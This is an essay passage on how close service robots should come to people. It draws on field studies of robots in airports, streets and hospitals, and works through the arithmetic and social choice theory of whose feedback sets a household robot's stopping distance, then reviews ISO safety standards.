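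In another scene, a robot stops in the path of a couple and a mother with a child. They wait a few seconds, then start to walk around it. The robot starts moving again at almost the same moment, and the mother has to pull the child along to get past. Brown and colleagues call this the halting problem. People can't tell whether a stationary robot is giving way or stuck, so they don't know whose turn it is to move.

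The researchers picked 40 episodes from the six hours and transcribed 22 of them, choosing the ones that showed such problems most clearly. The scenes therefore show what can go wrong but not how often it does, and the robots moved without trouble much of the time. The airport's cleaners preferred to run the robots at night, and they also prevented some problems by taking over when a robot got too close to people. *Is Robot Labor Labor?* (2026) discusses research on the maintenance, supervision and other unseen work that keeps such robots going, and the people in the café queue did a little of that work without pay.

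Some pedestrians can't easily make way for a robot. Someone in a wheelchair may have no room to turn on a narrow pavement, and a blind person may not notice a quiet robot. Cheon and Shin cite an earlier study of a public trial, which found that sidewalk robots distracted and obstructed people and caused accessibility problems. In Seoul, Cheon and Shin noticed that tactile paving, the raised strips that guide blind pedestrians, affected how well the robots could move. A robot stuck on these strips blocks the part of the pavement that a blind person most depends on.

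These pedestrians would most mislead a robot that learned how much room to leave by observing how people move around it. A wheelchair user who stays where she is because she can't get past would look like someone who doesn't mind the robot being so close.

### Hospitals and an office

Hospital staff may encounter a delivery robot all day, rather than for a few seconds as pedestrians do. *Robots in organizations* (Mutlu and Forlizzi, 2008) studied how different units of one hospital reacted to the same autonomous delivery robot. The post-partum units, which care for mothers after birth, made it part of their work and social life. In the medical units, where staff couldn't tolerate interruptions and the corridors were busy and cluttered, the robot seemed to take more effort than it saved, and staff resisted it.

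Bakadesuyo's *How do people react to a robot colleague?*, a blog post about the research, quotes staff from two wards where the robot behaved the same way. A worker on the post-natal ward called it "my buddy". One on the cancer ward complained that "it doesn't have the manners we teach our children", and was insulted that people stood aside for patients while the robot drove straight on. The post also reports that some staff kicked the robot.

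Both groups worked in the same hospital, so a separate setting for each country would not have helped. The difference seems to have come from how busy people were and how much they benefited from the robot. The friend who gets an occasional cup from the tea robot has less reason to put up with being crowded than the owner, who gets tea every day.

People can be more forgiving of a robot they find charming. Norwegian SciTech News' *An automated box on wheels — with personality* (2021) describes hospital transport robots that spoke in a strong local dialect. People found them pushy and a little rude, but fun. According to ELE Times, the robots initially had priority over everyone else in the lifts. One nurse had to get out in the basement with a patient who was recovering from treatment and wait until the robot had finished. The patient had even less say in this than the nurse, and may not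 have shared the view that the robots were fun.

A robot that treats one person specially can also affect the people around that person. In *Ripple Effects of an Embedded Social Agent*, Lee, Kiesler and colleagues (2012) had a talking robot about 1.4 metres tall deliver snacks to 21 people on one floor of a university building. Each took part for two months. After four deliveries, the robot began to make personal remarks to half of them, such as comments on their favourite snack or how often they had been out.

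The robot visited people at their office doors, where colleagues often listened. One participant felt a little jealous when the robot praised a colleague for always being at her desk. Others decided that the robot had a crush on a woman in their corridor because it visited her first and seemed to talk to her longest. However, the recordings showed that it spoke as many words to her as to anyone else.

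The people who felt left out were users who had their own deliveries and conversations with the robot. The experiment is therefore weaker evidence about someone like the friend, who has no relationship with the robot, but it does suggest that he will notice how the robot treats its owner. If it stops 50 centimetres from her and a metre and a half from him, he might feel relieved or slighted.

Onlookers also taught each other how to treat the robot. One participant became more polite to it after hearing a colleague say goodbye properly. Another told the robot that somebody would probably program its choices. An officemate accused the participant of making the robot feel bad, and the participant apologised to it on its next visit.

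The statistics on politeness are less clear than these stories. Lee and colleagues write that, over the weeks, fewer people took their snack before the robot invited them to. But the averages printed next to that sentence rise from 5% in the early visits to 18% in the later ones, so either the numbers or the labels must be wrong.

### Why so little of this reaches the robot

If an office can develop a custom of being nice to a robot, its users will be reluctant to criticise the robot in front of others. A guest in a home has another reason to keep quiet, because the robot belongs to the host. He might well ask a waiter to stand further back, but complaining about the tea robot could sound like criticising the host's taste or hospitality. This inference from an office may not hold in a living room, since people may be franker with friends than with colleagues.

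Most people who pass a robot in the street walk on. *Peek into the 'White-Box'* (2025) reports a field study in which researchers secretly controlled robots that appeared unsure what to do. Passers-by stepped in to help 29 times in 15.5 hours, about twice an hour. The researchers interviewed 24 people who had engaged with the robot and 21 who had left without doing so. A robot that learned only from the people who engaged with it would have missed the views of the other 21.

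Interviews also miss some people. In Seoul, people tended to mistake Cheon and Shin, two women approaching strangers, for missionaries. A delivery rider brusquely told them not to bother him, then apologised when he found out they were researchers. Others presumably hurried past before the two could explain. Anyone who disliked the robots enough to take a different street would not have met the researchers.

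People who want to complain may not find anyone to complain to. An employee of the robot company in Seoul watched a robot's journey from a distance, then slipped into a shop to avoid being seen by the customer collecting the food. ACME's operators also kept out of the way where they could. In both cases, the person hiding was the only one nearby who could have changed what the robot did.

*Mutlu's work on robots in NewScientist* (UW–Madison College of Letters & Science, 2010) reports that Aethon, the robot's manufacturer, was using the research to improve the robot's design. So the hospital staff's complaints, at least, reached the company, after researchers had collected and published them. The kicks were more direct feedback, but the robot had no means of learning from them.

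Even when a bystander reacts right in front of the robot, its software may count the reaction as an improvement. If the friend steps back, his personal space moves with him, and the personal-space penalty in the cost formula described earlier falls. The formula doesn't record that he, not the robot, moved. Similarly, a delivery robot that has to reach its destination quickly benefits when pedestrians jump aside, because this shortens its trip.

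### Whether stepping aside could count as feedback

A designer could instead treat the step as a sign that the robot came too close. How much it reveals depends on how often comfortable people step aside as well. If $U$ means that a person is uncomfortable, $C$ that they are comfortable, and $S$ that they step aside, then

$$P(U \mid S) = \frac{P(S \mid U)\,P(U)}{P(S \mid U)\,P(U) + P(S \mid C)\,P(C)}$$

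Suppose one pedestrian in five is uncomfortable with a delivery robot. 90% of the uncomfortable people step aside, and so do 60% of the others, out of courtesy or because they were going that way. The probability that someone who steps aside is uncomfortable is then $0.18/(0.18+0.48)$, or 27%. The robot learns very little from seeing someone step aside, since the probability was already 20%.

The friend's step back could be stronger evidence of discomfort, because the robot has already stopped in front of him and he doesn't need to let it through. Suppose that half of uncomfortable guests step back and only one in twenty comfortable guests does. His step then raises the probability that he is uncomfortable from the same 20% to 71%. If he stays where he is, the probability falls only to 12%, because the other half of the uncomfortable guests are too polite to move or are sitting down.

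These numbers are made up, but the difference between the two cases should hold for most realistic values. A step back from a robot that has stopped is a better signal than a step aside from one that is moving, but it can still be misread. The women in the airport queue stepped back from a robot that needed to pass, and a robot that took this as a complaint would have retreated from people who were inviting it through.

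*Leveraging Sidewalk Robots for Walkability-Related Analyses* (2025) used delivery robots to record how pedestrians moved. People walked in stable, direct lines on wide, empty pavements and more hesitantly on narrow, crowded ones. A robot that took hesitation as a sign of discomfort would therefore overestimate how uncomfortable it made people on narrow, crowded pavements.

People can also react long before the robot is close. At the two Japanese ACME sites, operators walked with a suitcase-shaped robot and said "Excuse me" when they thought they had disturbed someone. Often nobody was near the robot when they said it, because the other person had already changed course. A robot that measured only its closest distance to people would have recorded that it left them plenty of room.

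A designer could vary the robot's distance to test whether people step back out of discomfort or courtesy. If the robot stopped one metre from half its visitors and a metre and a half from the rest, courtesy should make about the same share step back in both groups. If a larger share stepped back at one metre, that would show that the distance made some of them uncomfortable. This test needs many visitors, so a hotel could run it much more easily than one household. The robot would also sometimes stand too close to people who never agreed to be in an experiment.

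### What it costs to record people

All of these signals require the robot to watch people who haven't asked it to. Researchers who film in public often do so without asking each person. Brown and colleagues had written permission from the airport and the consent of the cleaning staff, but asking hundreds of passengers would have been impractical. They wore signs, put one on the robot, kept their cameras visible and blurred faces in the published images. They also turned the camera away from bystanders who seemed uncomfortable.

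Turning the camera away from people who seemed to dislike it was considerate, but it also removes some of the evidence that a study of bystanders most needs. People who dislike being near the robot may look much like people who dislike the camera. If the recordings leave out both, passengers will appear more relaxed than they were.

Marpally and colleagues had to follow different rules at different ACME sites. George Mason and Carnegie Mellon did not anonymise the people in their video. The sites in Singapore, in Michigan and at Keio University blurred faces, while those in Spain, in Bonn and at the museum masked whole bodies. Ethics boards at four institutions, including those in Singapore and Bonn, exempted the project from full review because it only observed people in public places. The researchers plan to publish the dataset, in which people filmed at George Mason will be easier to recognise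 than those filmed in Bonn.

Masking makes the pictures harder for ordinary vision software to use, so the researchers also supply each person's outline and joint positions. These may be enough for learning about distance, because a robot could record a step back as a change of position without keeping a picture of anyone's face. It would lose facial expressions, but those are probably a less reliable signal than movement.

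People can behave differently when they know or suspect that a robot is watching them. *Let's Be Honest*, by Forlizzi, Saensuksopa and colleagues, tested how people behaved around snacks with a robot present. People suspected that the robot was monitoring them and paid it more attention, but took more snacks. If guests at home had similar suspicions, some of their discomfort would come from the camera, and changing the robot's distance would not relieve it.

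The usual justification for filming passers-by doesn't apply in a home either. The guidelines that Brown and colleagues followed allow recording without consent where people don't usually expect privacy. The friend expects some privacy in a living room, and a sign on the robot would give him little choice once he was sitting with his host.

When a visitor steps back from the robot, how much it needs to store depends on whether it adjusts its distance for all visitors or only for him. It could add his step back to an anonymous count and use that to adjust the default for everyone who visits. That protects his privacy, but in a home with few guests it would take a long time to have any effect, and the new distance might still not suit him. To give him in particular more room next time, the robot would have to recognise him, which means storing his face, voice or some other identifying detail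 with a note that he doesn't like it to come close.

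## Theory: what happens to people who gave no feedback

Researchers have not yet had one person train a robot and another judge where it stops, so this section uses arithmetic instead. A second invented household has a robot much like the tea robot. The owner wants it to stop at 60 centimetres, her partner wants 100, and visitors want 140. Real visitors would disagree, but using one figure for all of them keeps the sums short.

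| Person | Preferred distance | Share of encounters | Share of feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Owner | 60 cm | 50% | 90% |
| Partner | 100 cm | 30% | 10% |
| Visitors | 140 cm | 20% | 0% |

An encounter is any time the robot approaches someone. The owner gives most of the feedback because she set the robot up and has the app on her phone. Her partner occasionally scores the robot, and visitors have no way to do so.

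### The distance the robot learns

Suppose the robot learns a single distance $d$ for everybody, and its training makes the squared error over the feedback as small as possible, as the copying rule described earlier does. If $f_i$ is a person's share of the feedback and $p_i$ is the distance that person prefers, the robot minimises

$$L(d) = \sum_i f_i\,(d - p_i)^2$$

and the solution is the average of the preferred distances, weighted by feedback:

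$$d = 0.9 \times 60 + 0.1 \times 100 + 0 \times 140 = 64 \text{ cm}$$

Because the visitors gave no feedback, their preference is multiplied by zero, and the robot would stop at 64 centimetres whether they wanted 140 or 300. This happens without anyone deciding that the visitors' comfort matters less than the owner's.

Weighting people by their share of encounters gives a different answer:

$$d = 0.5 \times 60 + 0.3 \times 100 + 0.2 \times 140 = 88 \text{ cm}$$

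The preferences are the same in both sums, so the 24 centimetres between them come entirely from who gave the feedback.

Statisticians often correct an unbalanced sample by giving more weight to the people it underrepresents. Here each person's feedback would get a weight of $e_i/f_i$, where $e_i$ is their share of encounters and $f_i$ is their share of feedback. The weight is about 0.56 for the owner and 3 for the partner. For visitors it is 0.2 divided by zero, which is undefined, so this method can correct for people who gave little feedback but not for people who gave none.

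The corrected average for the two residents, without visitors, is 75 centimetres. If the designer includes visitors and guesses that they want 90, the average rises only to 78. So the designer needs both the right weights and a decent estimate of what visitors want, and that estimate has to come from outside the household.

### What each distance costs the others

Squared error treats a robot that stops 10 centimetres too close as no worse than one that stops 10 centimetres too far away. Most people would probably rather lean forward for a cup than have a machine crowd them. Suppose each centimetre too close is three times as bad as each centimetre too far. The cost to a person who prefers $p$ is then

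$$c(d) = \begin{cases} 3\,(p-d) & \text{if the robot is too close} \\ d-p & \text{if it is too far away} \end{cases}$$

Moving the robot back by one centimetre lowers the penalty by three points in each encounter with someone who still wants more room and raises it by one point in every other encounter. The move therefore reduces the total penalty as long as more than a quarter of encounters are with people who want more room. The best single distance is the 75th percentile of preferred distances, counted by encounter. Half of the encounters are with someone who wants 60 centimetres and the next 30% with someone who wants 100, so the 75th percentile is 100 centimetres.

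A designer might instead protect the most sensitive person and choose 140. The last column below gives the average cost per encounter in points.

| Rule | Distance | Owner | Partner | Visitors | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average by feedback | 64 cm | 4 cm too far | 36 cm too close | 76 cm too close | 80 |
| Average by encounters | 88 cm | 28 cm too far | 12 cm too close | 52 cm too close | 56 |
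| 75th percentile of encounters | 100 cm | 40 cm too far | as preferred | 40 cm too close | 44 |
| Most sensitive person | 140 cm | 80 cm too far | 40 cm too far | as preferred | 52 |

The three-to-one ratio is a guess, but 100 centimetres remains the best single distance for any ratio between 1 and 4. Above 4, the best distance jumps to 140 centimetres.

At 140 centimetres the owner, who uses the robot most, has to get up for her tea. The rule also lets one very sensitive guest set the distance for the whole house, so if a cousin wanted three metres, everyone would get that. And it protects people only from a robot that comes too close. A designer who wanted to minimise the largest loss to anyone, counting the owner's inconvenience too, would choose 120 centimetres, where the owner and the visitors each lose 60 points.

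None of these rules helps visitors if the designer applies it to feedback instead of encounters. The owner supplies 90% of the feedback, so the 75th percentile of the feedback is 60 centimetres, which is closer than the average of 64. A rule that protects the most sensitive person who gave feedback would use the partner's distance of 100 centimetres. The robot can therefore still crowd every guest, even if the designer penalises crowding heavily.

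### When people choose between two stops

Many reward models learn from people's choices between two recordings. This looks like measuring preferences when there is a single owner, but it amounts to holding an election when several people disagree. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) makes this point and surveys work that applies social choice theory, the mathematical study of how groups combine conflicting preferences, to the training of language models. Robot training also uses the Bradley–Terry formula, so the paper's main result carries over.

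With unlimited comparisons and a reward that can take any value for each option, the fitted model satisfies

$$\text{Borda}(y) = \mathbb{E}_{z}\left[\sigma\big(r(y) - r(z)\big)\right]$$

The left side is the share of people who prefer option $y$ to a randomly drawn alternative $z$. The right side is the share the model predicts from the rewards $r$, where $\sigma$ converts a difference in reward into a probability. The predicted share always rises with the reward of $y$, so the model ranks options by the left side, as the voting method called the Borda count does.

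Suppose the household compares recordings of the robot stopping at 60, 100 and 140 centimetres, and each person's choices count in proportion to how often they encounter the robot. The partner likes 100 best and prefers 140 to 60. The Borda scores are 50% for 60 centimetres, 65% for 100 and 35% for 140, so the robot learns to stop at 100. Halpern and colleagues note that Borda tends to favour such compromises over options that some people love and others hate.

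Adding a recording in which the robot stops at 50 centimetres changes the robot's top-ranked distance from 100 to 60, even though everyone in the household likes 50 less than 60. The score for 60 rises to 67% because 60 wins every comparison with 50. The score for 100 falls to 60% because the owner, who accounts for half of the comparisons, prefers 50 to 100.

Halpern and colleagues discuss this kind of weakness in language models, which can produce many near-copies of one answer. A robot that does its practice runs close to its owner would record many close stops, with the same effect. The designer or the software determines what is recorded, and therefore partly determines the result of the election.

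Developers also often reduce conflicting judgements to a majority vote before training, according to the same survey. In this household, the owner would win a vote between 60 and 100 centimetres by 90% to 10%, and the training data would record the result as unanimous. The partner's feedback, which moved the average by four centimetres, would have no effect on the outcome.

A better voting method would not remove these problems. Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues (2024), in *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback*, give an example with 23 voters and three options in which three well-known methods elect three different winners. They also cite the economist Kenneth Arrow, who proved in 1951 that when there are at least three options, only a dictatorship can turn any set of individual rankings into one consistent group ranking, respect unanimous preferences,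 and rank two options without regard to any third. The recording at 50 centimetres broke the last of these conditions. A robot that listens only to its owner meets all of them, because she is the dictator, but it ignores her guests' preferences.

Distance is one of the easier things to vote on because each person has a favourite distance and likes others less the farther they are from it in either direction. This rules out circular majorities like those in the example by Conitzer and colleagues, where A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. Such majorities can return when people vote on distance, speed and loudness together.

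### Exaggerating to get one's way

So far, everyone in the household has been honest. The partner, who wants 100 centimetres and gets 64, has a reason not to be. If the robot averages by feedback, the partner could bring it to 100 by claiming to want 460 centimetres:

$$0.9 \times 60 + 0.1 \times 460 = 100$$

The owner could reply by claiming to want less than 60, and both would soon be teaching the robot distances that neither likes.

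*Multi-Principal Assistance Games* (Fickinger, Zhuang and colleagues, 2020) studies the general form of this problem. In an assistance game, a robot acts for a person, called the principal, without initially knowing what that person wants. The paper extends the game to several principals and has the robot maximise the sum of their payoffs. It warns that principals may mislead the robot, and examines how far they are discouraged from doing so when it means acting against their own preferences. In the household, this deterrent depends on how people teach the robot. Typing 460 cm into an app has no drawback for the partner, but if the robot actually stops 4.6 metres away during the lesson, the partner has to walk over for every cup.

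The 75th-percentile rule is less open to manipulation. If the robot knows everyone's preferences and stops at 100 centimetres, the owner can't move the 75th percentile by claiming to want 10, and a visitor can't move it by claiming to want three metres. This works because preferences about distance have the simple shape described above. When preferences can take any shape, Gibbard's theorem implies that any method with three or more possible outcomes either makes someone a dictator or sometimes rewards strategic behaviour.

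*Multi-Principal Assistance Games*, a follow-up by Fickinger, Critch and colleagues (2020), avoids the theorem by letting the people work before the robot does. If they earn a large enough part of the total reward through their own actions, they do best by pursuing what they want, and the robot can infer their preferences from that. Two residents would come fairly close to this setup if they fetched their own tea for a week while the robot watched how they moved around each other.

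If the designer lists a visitor as a principal, the sum of payoffs includes his, but he gives the robot no feedback from which to infer what that payoff is. His choice of seat may be some evidence. If he picks the chair farthest from the robot, he may want more distance from it, or he may have sat where his host pointed.

### Recognising people, and the sofa

Most of the conflict disappears if the robot can tell the residents apart. It can then stop at 60 centimetres for the owner and 100 for the partner, and neither loses any points. Visitors gain only if the robot also has a separate default for them. If it uses its general average of 64 centimetres for anyone it doesn't recognise, visitors lose 228 points each time. Since they account for a fifth of the encounters, the average loss over all encounters is about 46 points, compared with 44 when the robot stops at 100 centimetres for everybody.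 Personalization without a decent default is therefore slightly worse for this household than no personalization, and the whole loss falls on visitors.

The robot can apply the default to visitors without identifying them. It has to notice that someone is neither the owner nor the partner, so those are the only two faces it needs to store. It also has to keep the owner's and partner's feedback out of the default.

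Recognising each person is no longer enough when the owner and a visitor sit on the same sofa, because the robot's distance from one limits its distance from the other. If they sit $s$ centimetres apart and the robot stops 60 centimetres from the owner, it can be at most $60 + s$ centimetres from the visitor. If the visitor wants 140 centimetres, the robot can satisfy both only when they sit at least 80 centimetres apart.

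Two people side by side might have 60 centimetres between them. If the robot stops directly in front of the owner, its distance from the visitor is

$$\sqrt{60^2 + 60^2} \approx 85 \text{ cm}$$

which is 55 centimetres too close. It can do better by coming diagonally from the owner's other side, where it would be 111 centimetres from the visitor, or from beyond the armrest, where it would be 120. No position gives the visitor 140.

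If the robot puts the visitor first and stays 140 centimetres from him, it can come no closer than 126 centimetres to the owner when it is directly in front of her. From beyond the armrest, it could come within 80 centimetres of her. With the three-to-one weighting, the pair's combined penalty is 165 points if the robot stops 60 centimetres in front of her, 66 if it stops at 126, and 20 if it stops 80 centimetres away beyond the armrest. Choosing the better side of the sofa matters more here than deciding whose preference wins, though many sofas stand against a wall or beside a lamp, which could block the robot.

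People would solve this without calculating distances, since the owner could take both cups and pass one along. A robot could hand both cups to the owner if its designers treated serving two people as one task instead of two separate approaches.

### A country average as a starting guess

The default for visitors has to come from somewhere, and a survey average for the country is an obvious candidate. Suppose the average preferred distance there is 90 centimetres and individuals vary around it with a standard deviation of 30. The robot later gets one reading of what a particular visitor wants, perhaps from where he moves his chair. Readings are imprecise, with an error of about 20 centimetres. If all these variations follow bell curves, the best estimate after a reading $x$ is

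$$\hat{p} = \mu + \frac{\sigma_p^2}{\sigma_p^2 + \sigma_e^2}\,(x - \mu)$$

Here $\mu$ is the country average, $\sigma_p$ is the spread between people and $\sigma_e$ is the reading error. The fraction is $900/(900+400)$, so the robot moves its estimate about 69% of the way from the average to the reading. A reading of 140 centimetres raises the estimate from 90 to about 125 centimetres.

If the designer had used the wrong country and started from 110 instead, the estimate after the same reading would be about 131. That one reading would shrink the 20-centimetre error in the starting guess to 6 centimetres. Further readings would shrink it more, as the table shows for a visitor whose readings are always 140.

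| Readings so far | Estimate from a start of 90 cm | Change if the start is 20 cm higher |
|---|---|---|
| None | 90 cm | 20 cm |
| One | 125 cm | 6 cm |
| Two | 131 cm | 4 cm |
| Three | 134 cm | 3 cm |

This is reassuring for people who come back often. But many guests come only once, and the robot makes its first approach before it has any reading of them. The starting guess matters most for these guests, who also have the least influence over the robot.

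People who gave no feedback also need a default distance above the average. If being too close is three times as bad as being too far, the best first stop is again the 75th percentile. For a bell curve, that is 0.67 standard deviations above the average, or 110 centimetres here. In the invented household, this default would leave visitors 30 centimetres too close instead of 76. If the robot also recognised the two residents, the average penalty would fall to 18 points, compared with 44 for the best single distance.

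The country itself adds little to this. By the earlier rough estimates (a spread of 14 centimetres between countries and 42 within them), knowing a stranger's country reduces the typical error of a guess from about 44 centimetres to 42. Sorokowska and colleagues offer their national averages as a reference point for future studies, which is a modest and sensible use.

### Stereotypes, and guessing where someone is from

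A country average becomes a stereotype when the robot relies on it too heavily, which happens in the formula if the designer sets the spread between people too low. If the designer assumes that people in a country differ from its average by only 10 centimetres, the fraction falls from 0.69 to 0.2, and the same reading of 140 moves the estimate only from 90 to 100. In effect, the robot treats the reading as probably not reflecting the visitor's preference. A shift of 20 centimetres in the country average would now change the estimate by 16 centimetres.

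Designers could easily make this mistake, because national averages attract attention, while papers tend to put the variation within countries in a supplement. A robot that had the right average but underestimated this variation would treat every guest as typical of their country and be slow to adjust to those who aren't.

A robot that wanted to use a visitor's country would also have to find it out. It could guess from his face, clothes or accent, and the gain from doing so is tiny. Imagine that half of the visitors come from a country with an average of 80 centimetres and half from one with an average of 100, that individuals vary by 30 within each, and that the robot guesses correctly 70% of the time. If it treats everyone alike and assumes 90, its typical error is

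$$\sqrt{30^2 + 10^2} \approx 31.6 \text{ cm}$$

If the robot uses the guess properly, it assumes 94 centimetres for one group and 86 for the other, which reduces the typical error to about 31.4 centimetres. Sorting guests by appearance would reduce the error by about two millimetres, and even perfect knowledge of their countries would reduce it by only 1.6 centimetres.

But choosing a distance based on a person's appearance can do real harm. Appearance is better evidence of a person's ancestry than of where he learned his manners, so the robot might keep a foreigner's distance from a visitor who has lived in Munich all his life. Psychologists have long treated standing farther from people of another ethnicity, or from disabled people, as a sign of prejudice. A guest who saw the robot keep back from him but not from the guest beside him would have good reason to interpret it the same way,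 whatever its programmers intended.

If a manufacturer uses country averages at all, it can set one default for all unknown visitors based on where it sells the robot. This default will be slightly wrong for guests from abroad, but it treats people in the same room alike without guessing anything about them. An error of 20 centimetres on the first visit matters, but it is smaller than the typical difference between two people from the same country.

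### Whose preference should count

The arithmetic shows how each rule affects the household, but choosing between the rules means deciding whose comfort matters and how much. The owner has an obvious claim because she paid for the robot, meets it most often, and it is her home. Guests already accept her choices about the heating, the music and the dog. The ordinary assistance game builds in this view by having the robot serve one person, the principal.

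The owner's authority over her living room doesn't obviously include how close a machine may come to someone else's body, though. Hosts usually call off a boisterous dog when a guest flinches. Her defenders can answer that a guest is free to speak up or leave, but he may keep quiet to avoid offending her. Her claim to decide the distance is weakest against her partner, who lives there too, can't go home to escape the robot, and had 30% of the encounters but gave 10% of the feedback.

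Research on personalization supports following a guest's preferences as much as the owner's, since a guest is an individual too, although people sometimes take it to favor the owner. Ozbey and colleagues open with the example of a robot serving drinks at a crowded gathering, which one person expects and others find distracting or risky. Predicting each person's opinion doesn't settle whether the robot should serve drinks, because it can't follow conflicting opinions at once.

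Conitzer and colleagues say that the preferences of everyone the system affects, the "stakeholder population", would ideally count. Where asking everyone is impractical, they suggest surveying a representative sample, electing representatives, or letting people delegate their say to others. They add that small children and animals might need someone to represent them. A household can't sample its future guests, but a manufacturer could recruit a few hundred people to visit homes where somebody else has trained the robot, and use their reactions to set the default.

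"Everyone affected" still leaves open how to count. Suppose the 20% of encounters with visitors involve ten different people. Counting encounters gave an average of 88 centimetres. Counting each of the twelve people once gives

$$\frac{60 + 100 + 10 \times 140}{12} = 130 \text{ cm}$$

If the robot gave each person equal weight, a friend who visits twice a year would count as much as the owner, who meets the robot every day. The owner would probably switch it off. Counting each encounter equally seems fairer when momentary comfort is at stake, but it gives very little protection to someone who visits rarely and finds the robot frightening.

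Conitzer and colleagues wrote mainly about large AI models that serve millions of people, where a collective decision is hard to avoid. A household robot can often avoid one by keeping a different distance from each person. The question of whose preference should count then arises only for the default distance and in situations like the sofa.

Others, including Xiao and colleagues, want the robot to follow local custom, and Hall's worry about exporting American assumptions also supports this. But custom is a better guide to which side the robot should pass people on than to how close it should come to them.

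A further difficulty with custom is that a norm can survive even if few people like it, because norms in Bicchieri's sense rest on what people expect of each other. A robot that copied such a norm would help to sustain it. It is also unclear how local a custom the robot should follow, since the owner and her partner may well have their own, which a visitor from next door may not share.

The last candidate is a minimum distance from strangers that the owner's feedback cannot reduce. In the household, the robot would still stop at 60 centimetres for the owner and 100 for the partner, but it would come no closer than, say, 110 to anyone else until that person invited it nearer. The drawback is mild, because a guest who likes robots only has to beckon or lean forward, which is easier than asking a host's robot to back off. The minimum should apply on the sofa too, although the owner would sometimes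 have to reach a little further.

Of these positions, the floor helps people who gave no feedback the most, because it doesn't depend on their giving any. It also gives a lot of power to whoever sets it. A company whose engineers are young and used to robots might think 70 centimetres is generous, but a floor that low would barely change how close the household's robot comes to visitors.

### What the safety standard covers

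A safety standard is one way to set a minimum that companies don't choose for themselves. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) has had a safety standard for such robots since 2014, *Robots and robotic devices* (ISO 13482), which it reviewed and confirmed in 2020. It covers mobile servant robots, which travel around and handle objects for people, and this includes a robot that brings tea.

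Its definition of a user covers both the operator, who changes the robot's settings and starts and stops it, and the beneficiary of the robot's service. A visitor is therefore a user when the robot brings him a cup. When the robot drives past him with the owner's cup, he is one of the "other exposed persons" whose knowledge, experience and physical condition the manufacturer has to consider when identifying hazards. In both cases he is also a "safety-related object", a term that covers any human, pet or property to be protected from harm.

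The standard does use distance. The manufacturer defines a safeguarded space, in which the robot must respond to a person, such as by slowing down, changing course or stopping, and a protective stop space, in which it must stop. But these spaces exist to prevent harm, and a slow robot needs very little room for that. Suppose a robot moves at 30 centimetres per second, takes 0.3 seconds to react and then brakes within 5 centimetres, so that it can stop within about 14 centimetres. A visitor who wants 140 centimetres of space would be uncomfortable with this robot 64 centimetres away, even though it could stop half a metre short of him.

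Critics disagree about how much the standard leaves out. Salvini, Paez Granados and Billard (2021) argue in *On the Safety of Mobile Robots Serving in Public Spaces* that it lacks requirements to protect pedestrians and bystanders and treats public places as if they had the same hazards as homes and offices. They name crowds, misbehaviour, social norms and proxemics as features of public places that affect safety. The standard does mention "other exposed persons", so the criticism is stronger about missing specific requirements than about the general duty to consider bystanders.

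Social norms about distance apply in a living room as well as in the public places Salvini and colleagues associate them with. Salvini, Paez-Granados and Billard (2022) later used "bystanders" loosely for laypeople of any age, gender or condition who are near a robot. That description fits the partner and the visitors as well as someone on a pavement.

*Who Owns The Robot?* (2025), a study of public views on robots meant to support wellbeing, says that the 2014 standard doesn't appear to address psychological and emotional safety. It also cites earlier work that found a regulatory gap for robots in private homes. Its participants wanted manufacturers to test robots on a varied group of people. A report described in Loughborough University's *Clearer rules needed to keep home care robots safe, ethical and effective* calls for standards tailored to homes, where children, pets and untrained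 users are present. It recommends that countries base these standards on models like ISO 13482 and enforce them through legislation and certification.

ISO is replacing the 2014 edition. The draft it circulated for a vote, ISO's *Robotics* (2024), covers service robots in personal and professional use and adds clauses on cybersecurity, data protection and riding in lifts. It also touches on comfort, with about a page on mental stress and a clause on people's awareness of robots. ISO registered the final draft for formal approval in July 2025.

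In an interview for IEEE Spectrum's *Home Robot Safety Is All About Relationships* (2026), Jae-Seong Lee, a technology policy researcher at South Korea's Electronics and Telecommunications Research Institute, criticises the revision for leaving its hardest problems to non-binding guidance. Lee says the framework acknowledges non-contact hazards, such as unpredictable behaviour, but sets no binding criteria or test methods for hazards that arise from how people and robots affect each other. Lee considers visitors and children part of the normal conditions in a home.

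Lee also asks who gets to decide whose behaviour counts as normal. A standards committee has to pick some reference person, and can only choose whether to do so openly and involve the right people. Lee finds that the groups drafting the standard don't systematically include older adults, who are often the main intended users of care robots. Committees that wrote a minimum distance into the standard would face the same problem. If they took the distance from laboratory experiments, it would be based largely on students and robotics staff.

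A standard could avoid part of this difficulty by prescribing a test instead of a distance. One person would train the robot for a week until it stopped where they liked. The tester would then seat somebody else in the chair, measure where the robot stopped, and ask that person where it should have stopped. The manufacturer would have to publish both figures. Buyers could then see how much one person's training changes the robot's behaviour towards other people, and a committee could limit that change without first agreeing on a single distance for the whole world.
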